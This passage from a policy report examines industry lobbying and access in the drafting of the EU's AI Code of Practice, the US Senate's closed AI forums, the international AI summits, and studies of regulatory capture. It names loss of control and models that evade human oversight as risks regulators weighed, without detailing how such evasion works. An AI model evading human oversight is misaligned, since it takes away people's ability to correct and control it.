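The most consequential part of the Code is its list of risks that providers must always assess. The first draft listed six. The final text treats one of these, the use of AI to automate AI research, as a capability that can lead to harm rather than a risk in itself. The table shows what happened to the other five.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
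|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control over AI | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Provider decides | Provider decides |

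The second draft divided risks into a mandatory list and a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included harm to democracy, the environment and fundamental rights. The lower tier therefore existed before the lobbying over discrimination began.

Early in 2025, Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU governments, whose representatives sit on the board that had to approve the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory found that both companies used identical words to ask for discrimination to be moved to the lower tier. The third draft made that change in March. A provider now had to look for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great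 concern".

The identical wording is good evidence that the two rivals worked from a shared text, perhaps supplied by a trade association or law firm. It is weaker evidence that their request influenced the chairs. The match between the request and the later change may be a coincidence, like the hospital association's perfect score in the earlier example, or the chairs may have heard the same argument from others.

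The final version did not restore discrimination to the mandatory list. However, each signatory must consider a wider set of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights and non-discrimination, and decide which are systemic for its model. A provider can therefore conclude that discrimination needs no further work. WITNESS, a human rights group that took part, regards the final text as a significant step for fundamental rights, but in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* it criticises the "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

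### Outside evaluators and copyright

The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the code kept a rule on outside testing. The first draft called for independent experts to test the most capable models before release. Someone from a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back against this. The companies also had a legal argument, because the Act's explanatory text leaves open the choice between internal and independent testing.

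The final text still requires independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A provider need not use them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions could become loopholes, since the provider appoints the evaluators and makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar. Even so, the measure goes further than the Act strictly requires.

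The same source said that the resistance over testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In a paper for the Swedish government, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The second draft called for providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft argued that such measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The third draft only required providers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. The final text dropped the measure, leaving five copyright measures instead of six.

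That omission matters because pirated books often reach AI companies as ready-made collections. Corporate Europe Observatory found at least two of its books in LibGen, a pirate library of 7.5 million works that Meta used in training. Under the final Code, companies should not crawl websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, but this does little about collections that others have already assembled.

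On other points the copyright chapter became firmer after March. Under the third draft, signatories would have committed to reasonable efforts to limit the risk of infringing output. Under the final version, they commit to technical safeguards against it and to forbidding infringing uses in their terms. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages web crawlers should leave alone, and other suitable machine-readable signals. Rights-holders consider robots.txt inadequate but, as Marcelin and Apraxine point out, have not agreed on a replacement.

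The drafters also dropped the second draft's performance indicators, which would have made it easier to measure whether a signatory had done what it promised. The chairs said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

### Why the text changed

The chairs say they followed the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fit the first condition well, since only a powerful model can contribute much to any of them. Discrimination fits it badly because a crude program can reject women's job applications just as an advanced one can, and the Act already has separate rules for high-risk uses such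 as recruitment. The third draft's condition for checking discrimination uses wording from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

This explanation has two problems. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risks. And the Act did not change between December and March. The same chairs had twice put discrimination on the mandatory list under the same definition, so something else must have made them read it differently. Between those months, they had received 336 submissions and met the providers again.

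American pressure was growing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill the technology, and the same month President Trump threatened tariffs in response to taxes and fines on American technology companies. But the best-documented intervention, a letter from the US Mission to the EU, became public in late April, about six weeks after the third draft. It could have affected the final text, which the experts finished in private, but that text is not clearly weaker than the third draft. The letter could therefore explain little beyond the loss of the measure on datasets.

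The need for signatures is a better explanation for the copyright changes. A voluntary code that no major provider signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and the companies knew it. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argue that the Commission had let signatures become the measure of success, which let companies bargain by threatening not to sign. If that is right, the concessions should be largest where the companies objected most, which was on copyright. The explanation also fits the decision by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to sign the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Concessions did not persuade Meta, which announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and never did.

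Finally, the chairs had views of their own. Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards, has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, so it is no surprise that this risk stayed mandatory throughout. The list the experts kept also overlaps with what the largest companies already study, since the Frontier Model Forum concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks. Lobbying isn't needed to explain either fact. Experts who already worried mainly about catastrophic harm could have thought discrimination fit the list least well, and welcomed a legal reason to move it.

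The most likely explanation for the change on discrimination is that companies objected and the Act's definition gave the chairs a respectable reason to agree. The case that lobbying changed the code is stronger on copyright, although there too the companies could argue that the Act requires only a policy. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on published drafts, a few leaked papers and the recollections of people who mostly disliked the result. Minutes of the provider workshops would help, especially if they showed whether anyone other than Google and Microsoft questioned the entry on discrimination. Carvalho asked for the minutes of five workshops. In February 2026 the Commission proposed that he limit his whole request to 15 documents, and he replied that EU law set no such limit. The Commission has since sent him several sets of attachments.

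### The contractors

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and CEPS, the think tank discussed earlier, to support the drafting. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant and won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which sells AI services with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Several model providers were paying members of CEPS.

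How much this matters depends on what the contractors did. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications and collected questions for meetings. The insiders said the consortium would also review or summarise written comments for the drafters. Each draft drew several hundred submissions, so a chair may read only the summary of a comment, and a summariser who wanted to weaken the Code could do so by leaving things out. No evidence has emerged that anyone did. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond to the campaign group.

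Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and that the Commission has wide discretion in choosing consultants. He still thought they could be a problem "from a political, democratic or representative point of view". The Commission's tender documents asked bidders to declare any conflict. It is not public whether the three declared these ties or whether anyone checked.

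In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, after what they described as the Commission's failure to respond, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the complaint focused on the two consultancies and argued that the Commission should reject any bidder with a commercial interest in the rules. The complaint cited a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about such contracts. This was probably the case about the Commission hiring BlackRock, an asset manager, to study how banking supervision should treat environmental and social factors. The Ombudsman concluded in the BlackRock case that the Commission should have been "more vigilant", according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*.

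The Ombudsman seems not to have published a decision on the 2025 complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists the three AI inquiries the Ombudsman had open in May 2026, and none concerns the contractors. The one on AI standards is the JTC 21 case.

### Who signed, and where the Code stands

On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the board of member states published their assessment that the Code was adequate. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Code risked slowing Europe's development of AI. Meta called the text an "over-reach" and did not sign, but it is still bound by the Act.

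Marcelin and Apraxine report that industry reactions to the code were mixed, and that civil society groups acknowledged improvements but wanted more. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) praises the drafting process as transparent and inclusive, and as a model for other governments. That seems too generous, because there are no public minutes of the provider workshops. The commentary does ask the AI Office to publish a report on how the drafting went, including which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies.

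Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) gave the harshest academic assessment in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, published in August. They compared the Code with the AI Act and with ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote in 2019, coding each for the future it describes, the risks it names and the people it makes responsible. The 2019 guidelines covered social and environmental well-being and gave citizens a role in overseeing AI. The Code focuses on documentation, evaluation and risk thresholds, and puts providers in charge of most of this under the AI Office's supervision. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that large technology companies have become "co-producers" of the rules that govern them, and they warn of regulatory capture.

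The narrowing that Oleart and Flores Moleón describe is real, but their method can't show what caused it, because they coded finished texts and did not look at the drafts or who had asked for what. A guide to complying with specific legal duties would be narrower than a statement of ethical principles even if no company had taken part. The 2019 group is also a poor example of advice free from industry, because it included companies, and Oleart and Flores Moleón themselves cite critics who thought its guidelines had been watered down. They also go too far in writing that the Code does not address environmental impact, since it includes a request for data on energy use from providers.

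The Act obliges providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the Code appears to excuse them in some circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that this exemption violates the law (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026). If the Commission is right, a company that wins a favourable clause during drafting can expect to keep it, because nobody will risk losing the other 39 measures to strike out one clause. The Ombudsman closed the case on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman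 encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

The Commission could still give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that needs no new vote in Parliament. Lagodinsky asked for one, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission in early 2026 how it would decide. The Code is already in daily use. In October the Commission published a guide to one of the Code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that draft rules from the same month would let the AI Office restart the five-year time limit for fining a provider each time it took one of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total.

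The AI Office also chairs a task force of signatories, which is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. Signing is free and gives a company a place on the task force. Writers, rights groups and most of the other participants in the drafting cannot join because they have no model to sign for.

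## Which AI risks were heard at closed forums and summits?

The experts who wrote the EU's Code kept catastrophic risks on the mandatory list and took discrimination off it. American senators and the hosts of the international AI summits have faced similar choices since 2023, and company executives had prominent places at both the Senate's forums and the summits. The Senate and the host governments issued the invitations, and there is no sign that anyone paid for a seat in the main room. Like the Code, these are cases of privileged access rather than paid access.

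### The Senate's closed forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who then led the US Senate, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject like AI. Between September and December, he and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the press and the public. At the first forum, more than 60 senators listened but could not ask questions, and each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, as Fortune (2023) reported. The hosts moderated the later sessions, which were smaller and more conversational.

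The forums were less secret than critics suggest. The hosts published the guests' names and written statements, so outsiders know what most organisations formally asked for, but they lack a record of the discussion. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, filled part of that gap by interviewing participants after each session.

The published lists contain 165 places, and a few people appear twice. The table sorts the places by employer. It counts Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who now chairs a think tank, as a company guest.

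| Forum | Companies and business associations | Unions | Think tanks and other non-profits | Academics | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening session | 14 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Innovation | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| High-impact uses | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Elections and democracy | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy and liability | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Transparency and copyright | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
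| Catastrophic risk | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| National security | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **73** | **16** | **49** | **20** | **7** |

Companies and their associations had 44% of the places, and unions and non-profits had 39%. Business was most heavily represented at the opening session, the only one that most senators attended. The senators' own list for that day has 31 names instead of 22 because some guests brought colleagues. Five of the nine extra people were executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Tesla and Palantir.

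Business guests wanted different things. News publishers and broadcasters came to the copyright session with the same complaint as the journalists' union, that AI companies had copied their work without permission. The number of seats each group had is also only a rough guide to who was heard. Several people told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of airtime in a two-hour session with 16 guests. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the same session, had no time to speak again about discrimination by banks.

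#### The argument over the format

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress should do it in public. The Republican Josh Hawley called the opening session "a giant cocktail party for Big Tech", according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). Warren also pointed out that the Senate could already question executives in public hearings, sometimes under oath. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six such hearings on AI oversight, which a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

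Schumer answered that the guests were a diverse group who had talked to each other "unvarnished", according to *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, published by Senate Democrats. He also told Axios (2023) that the chief executives had faced very tough questions and that companies would dislike some details of the eventual laws. Senator Mike Rounds, a co-host, said that the guests competed with one another and held differing views. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) reported that another co-host, Todd Young, challenged the critics to name someone who was missing. Bernie Sanders, usually a fierce critic of large companies, saw nothing wrong with the arrangement.

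The defence is more convincing for the later sessions than for the first. In the Federal Reserve research, privacy helped spontaneous argument more than prepared remarks, and three-minute speeches by chief executives are mostly prepared. The first session was private, but senators did not get to ask questions. *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, made the related point that prepared remarks do little for lawmakers who want to ask questions without looking uninformed.

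#### The session on catastrophic risk

Company figures were among the first to talk about threats to human existence. Schmidt and Elon Musk did so at the opening session, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke about open and closed models, according to an attendee who broke the forum's rules to brief Fortune.

The eighth forum, in December, dealt only with catastrophic risk. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds or less to state their "p(doom)", the probability they would give to AI causing a catastrophe. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, said at least 10%, while others said zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

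That observation is one guest's recollection of 17 short answers, and Russell had campaigned for a pause in training the most powerful models. Investors may also have put money into AI because they already thought the danger was small. The investors' presence did not keep the subject off the agenda, since OpenAI and Anthropic sent senior researchers to the same session.

### What the senators kept

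In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), a list of recommendations to the Senate's committees. The table compares the recommendations with what some participants had asked for in their statements and in public.

| Subject | Request | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | At least $32 billion a year (broad agreement) | Reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", not counting defence |
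| Privacy | A national privacy law (campaigners and some companies) | Support for a strong federal law |
| Voice and likeness | A federal right to one's own voice and likeness (actors' union), with free-speech limits (film studios) | Consider whether a law is needed, consistent with free speech |
| Discrimination | Compulsory tests before and after a system goes into use (civil rights lawyers) | Look for gaps in existing law and, if necessary, add rules case by case |
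| Liability | A clear statement that Section 230, which shields online platforms, does not cover generative AI (Legal Priorities Project) | Consider whether new standards are needed |
| Opaque models | A ban in high-stakes decisions when an understandable model is equally accurate (Cynthia Rudin of Duke University) | Explore whether and when to require explanations |
| Work | A legal right for nurses to bargain over AI (National Nurses United) | Consult workers and support retraining |
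| Military and intelligence uses | Safeguards without broad exemptions (American Civil Liberties Union) | More funding, and a review of whether to write the policy on autonomous weapons into law |
| Oversight | An expert regulator for digital platforms (Public Knowledge) | No proposal |

The senators were firmest about money. Their $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had chaired and which published its final report in 2021. One guest mentioned the figure at the opening session, and according to Axios (2023), participants at the innovation forum called it the minimum. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, attended both. The forums helped this existing proposal by letting the senators report that everyone at the innovation session supported it.

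Agreement among the guests seems to explain the rest of the table better than the number of company seats. Companies had only four of the 16 places at the forum on privacy and liability. Guests there largely agreed that the country needed privacy rules, and the senators endorsed a privacy law. The guests disagreed about Section 230, and the senators left it out of their roadmap. The only "Section 230" mentioned there is a defence law's section on careers for digital engineers. The four senators came from two parties and wanted proposals that both could support, so any idea that divided the parties was likely to become a suggestion to "consider" or "explore".

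Companies still benefited, because the United States had no general AI law and a failure to agree kept it that way. But some companies also failed to get their proposals adopted. OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported a new regulatory agency at a public hearing that spring, and several firms at the opening session favoured licences for AI developers. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing. The roadmap recommends neither an agency nor licences, and Krishna praised it.

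The senators gave catastrophic risk more attention than their critics recognized. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) is and how dangerous it would be, and to decide when a system is powerful enough to classify as a state secret. They were vaguer about discrimination, acknowledging that "some have concerns" about unequal effects. As in the EU's Code, they set out specific procedures for risks from a model's capabilities and mostly left harms from ordinary uses to existing law.

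The senators' proposals left out facial recognition entirely, although it had been a main topic of the forum that Clearview attended. The senators did suggest a ban on social scoring, which they associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The practice was easy to oppose because no American company at the forums was defending it.

#### Reactions to the roadmap

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from more than 20 people, including several who had attended the forums. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had spoken at the innovation forum, said that the closed process had stripped out corporate accountability and protections for rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who also attended, complained that research money would go to narrow technical work, although one participant after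 another had asked for research on AI's social effects.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, had the opposite complaint. He welcomed much of the document but thought too many of its provisions dealt with "overhyped" apocalyptic risks. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said that Clearview, Microsoft and Amazon had got far more airtime than human rights groups. Nobody from Amazon is on the guest list, so the complaint is wrong about the forums on at least that point.

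Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made the most serious accusation, that the forums had been a "stalling tactic". Congress had passed no general AI law by the time its term ended in January 2025, and delay would have suited companies that wanted no rules. But on the day of the first forum, Senator John Kennedy had predicted that nothing would come of it, because Congress had not passed a meaningful online privacy law in his seven years there. Committees could have moved bills while the forums were under way. The forums may have given senators an excuse to wait, but the Senate's record suggests it would probably have waited anyway.

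### Four international summits

Governments at the AI summits shifted their focus further from catastrophic risk than the Senate did. The table shows how the summits' final statements changed. All of the statements are voluntary, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes this about the results of the first three summits.

| Summit | Governments that signed | Civil society's part | Main concerns of the statement |
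|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Few places | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models, especially through cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Limited | Help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, alongside innovation and inclusion |
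| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or Britain | Steering committee and working groups, with restricted access to the main summit | Access to AI, jobs, market concentration, energy use and reliable information |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90, including the US and China | Working groups, official sessions and public admission | Access to AI, national sovereignty and locally useful innovation |

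Britain invited ministers, company leaders and researchers to Bletchley Park, and opened a smaller set of talks to its closest allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summit series as having two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one for American allies. Few civil society groups attended. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Kak said at the time that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

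Companies had a formal role at the Seoul summit. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu were among those that promised to write safety frameworks and keep the risks of their models to tolerable levels. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that the promises drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. This was the clearest case at any summit of companies supplying the substance of a safety measure, since three leading developers had in effect written the template that the others agreed to follow. Governments were left to work out separately what level of risk would be too high.

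France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and divided the preparation into five workstreams, on public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security. Safety had been the reason for the meeting and was now part of one workstream in five. Civil society groups and academics could join the steering committee and working groups, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the groups' impact varied.

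New Delhi was the most open of the four summits. The Indian government admitted the public and included civil society sessions in the official programme. But the organisers did not let civil society groups in on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, with heads of state and senior executives present. The best-known photograph shows Modi holding hands with the heads of AI companies, most of them American. Hickok and colleagues compare the summits to trade shows. They work for organisations that want a larger role for civil society, and they ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, so they saw the summit closely but also had a stake in the matter.

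The summits' funding is harder to trace than their guest lists. Hickok and colleagues do not discuss sponsorship. A company that pays for an exhibition stand or a reception near a summit does not necessarily gain influence over the declaration. A government also has its own reasons to put a chief executive who may build data centres next to its prime minister.

### Why catastrophic risk faded

Bletchley, where companies had the best access compared with everyone else and few civil society groups took part, produced the strongest statement on catastrophic harm. Paris and New Delhi brought in more outsiders, and their statements contained much less about it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if company access had pushed safety off the agenda. Hickok and colleagues credit wider participation with helping to bring equity, sovereignty and inclusion into the discussion. To that extent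 participation does explain the change, but the added participants were researchers and campaigners, many of whom had never thought catastrophic risk the most urgent problem.

The comparison does not rule out company influence. Critics of Bletchley saw the focus on distant catastrophe as an industry talking point, because it drew attention from harms that AI was already doing and might lead to rules that only the largest firms could afford. Critics of the Senate's roadmap attributed its emphasis on innovation to industry influence. Companies could have wanted both at different times, or different companies could have wanted different things. But if either emphasis can be read as a sign of capture, showing capture requires other evidence, such as drafts of the summit declarations with the comments on them, which nobody seems to have published.

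The host countries' priorities explain more. The series has no secretariat and no fixed agenda, so each host can largely start again. France chose its five workstreams before the Paris summit, and outside observers could already see the change of emphasis. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), an analysis written before the Paris meeting, recommended that the series keep its core focus on advanced AI, at least as a separate track. India, the first host from the poorer majority of the world, put access to computing power and locally useful AI at the centre, and a country without a leading AI company has less reason to focus a summit on safety tests of American ones.

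Companies could still have influenced a host long before its summit. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in late 2023, the French government resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French developer Mistral AI. Even if the Paris agenda reflected French priorities, French companies may have helped to form those priorities, and a list of who sat in the main room would not show that influence.

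Changes of government mattered most in the United States. President Biden had issued an order on AI safety just before the Bletchley summit. By the Paris summit, President Trump had revoked it, and Vice President Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States did not sign the summit's statement. Britain, which also had a new government, refused to sign for a different reason. It said the statement did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance, so its objection was partly that the text was too weak.

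Competition with China had a clearer effect on the Senate than on the summits. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in about 450 words when he opened the forum on national security. The roadmap cited the same rivalry as a reason to spend more on AI and to develop autonomous vehicles faster. China signed the summit statements in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not in Seoul, where the text on weapons and human oversight was the most specific. Vaguer wording may have been necessary to get more countries to sign, though two or three abstentions are too few to establish a pattern.

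The governments continued their work on catastrophic risk after the declarations moved on to other subjects. At Bletchley they commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and its second full edition appeared in the same month as the New Delhi summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits reviewers from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from 30 organisations it lists as civil society. One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

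Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028. Many of the same companies will probably attend both, so if the agenda changes again between them, that will be further evidence that the host influences it more than the attendees do.

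## What do studies of industry influence on AI policy show?

Systematic research on industry influence over AI policy is only a few years old, and most of it is descriptive. Researchers have interviewed experts, coded news articles and sorted the comments that companies, campaigners and members of the public sent to governments. We know fairly well what companies ask for and how they try to get it, but there is much less evidence on whether their money or access has changed policy.

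### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, report on 17 expert interviews from January and February 2024. They found the experts through employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people of different political views. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with think tank staff in the EU and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

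The interviewer asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. The interviewer then showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. The table below gives the six most common answers.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose the race with China; offering companies' own safety policies as the model for rules |
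| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying, often through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs and supplying the computing power they depend on |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about models while publicising their best uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

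An AI ethics researcher said that attention to generated text and images had drawn policymakers away from AI in policing, war and surveillance. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, where they knew more than anyone else, and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics. The staffer also described a form of selection, in which companies often supported academics who, the staffer thought, "genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs".

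Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that apply to the businesses using a model instead of the one that built it. Only three interviews touched on the popular theory that large AI companies want strict rules to keep out small rivals. One expert dismissed it because AI developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business, which is less true now.

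Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. The experts would have struggled to agree on a test for capture, because the paper defines it as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and they named 14 different goals that regulation should serve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

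The counts in the table show how many experts thought each channel important, but the most widely noticed channel may not be the most effective. The experts probably read much of the same news, and they chose from a list the interviewer gave them. Their views also date from early 2024, before the Senate's roadmap and the drafting of the EU's Code. Public records do support them on access. Wei and colleagues cite one count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and another in which 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

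The study covers only companies, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other interests can influence policy in their own ways. Gifts from supporters of RAND funded the work, and the lead author was a fellow at RAND, an American research organisation. The paper does not name the donors, and readers would need their names to hold philanthropic money to the same test as corporate money.

### A hundred news articles

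Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue every method that the industry uses. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and read earlier work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They ended up with 27 "mechanisms" in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations
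- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to companies they used to oversee
- market influence, such as standards that a group of companies sets by itself
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring or misreading existing laws
- influence on knowledge and debate, from funding research to exaggerating what AI can do

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from about 100 reports that the experts had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from a Google News search for stories on AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain during three periods, around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The first period also covered the final negotiations on the AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only stories from Reuters, which an earlier analysis had rated the most reliable of 11,520 news sites, and only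 those with a word such as "openai", "musk", "summit" or "antitrust" in the title. This left 683 stories. They judged 181 of these relevant from their titles and sampled 26 from the first period, 16 from the second and 33 from the third.

Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. Each pair then reviewed the passages behind their disagreements and settled on a joint answer, dropping a label if either reader still thought the evidence insufficient. For example, one reader had classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. The team removed that label because it decided that coercion required an explicit threat.

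An exact match is a strict standard when an article can have several labels out of 27. The 35 articles for which two people who had helped build the project chose no labels in common are harder to excuse. Discussion produces a single answer, but it doesn't show that another pair would have reached the same one.

In the end, the team counted 249 instances, 79 in the experts' 25 articles and 170 in the 75 from Reuters. Eleven Reuters articles had none. The most common categories were influence on debate and elusion of law. About half of the articles also contained an argument that, in the team's view, helped to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, appeals to the national interest in slightly fewer, and appeals to competitiveness in 12. The experts in the interviews had heard much the same arguments from companies,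 which is some reason to trust both studies on what companies say.

Arguments that a rule will stifle innovation are a more doubtful sign of capture, because a person can sincerely believe them and sometimes be right. Elusion is also a doubtful sign, because a company that breaks a privacy law has evaded the regulation but has not turned it in its own favour unless officials let it off. Neither Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture nor the one Wei and colleagues use would cover a breach by itself.

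Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that it cannot link the mechanisms to any regulatory outcome. Yet in the abstract they stress the "extent and breadth" of capture and ask the public to treat it as an emergency, which is more than 249 coded passages can support. They also write in their summary of the work that all 100 articles were published around the four events, but in the paper that condition applies only to the 75 from Reuters. Several foundations that support work critical of technology companies, including Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, fund the lab that led the study.

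#### What reporters don't see

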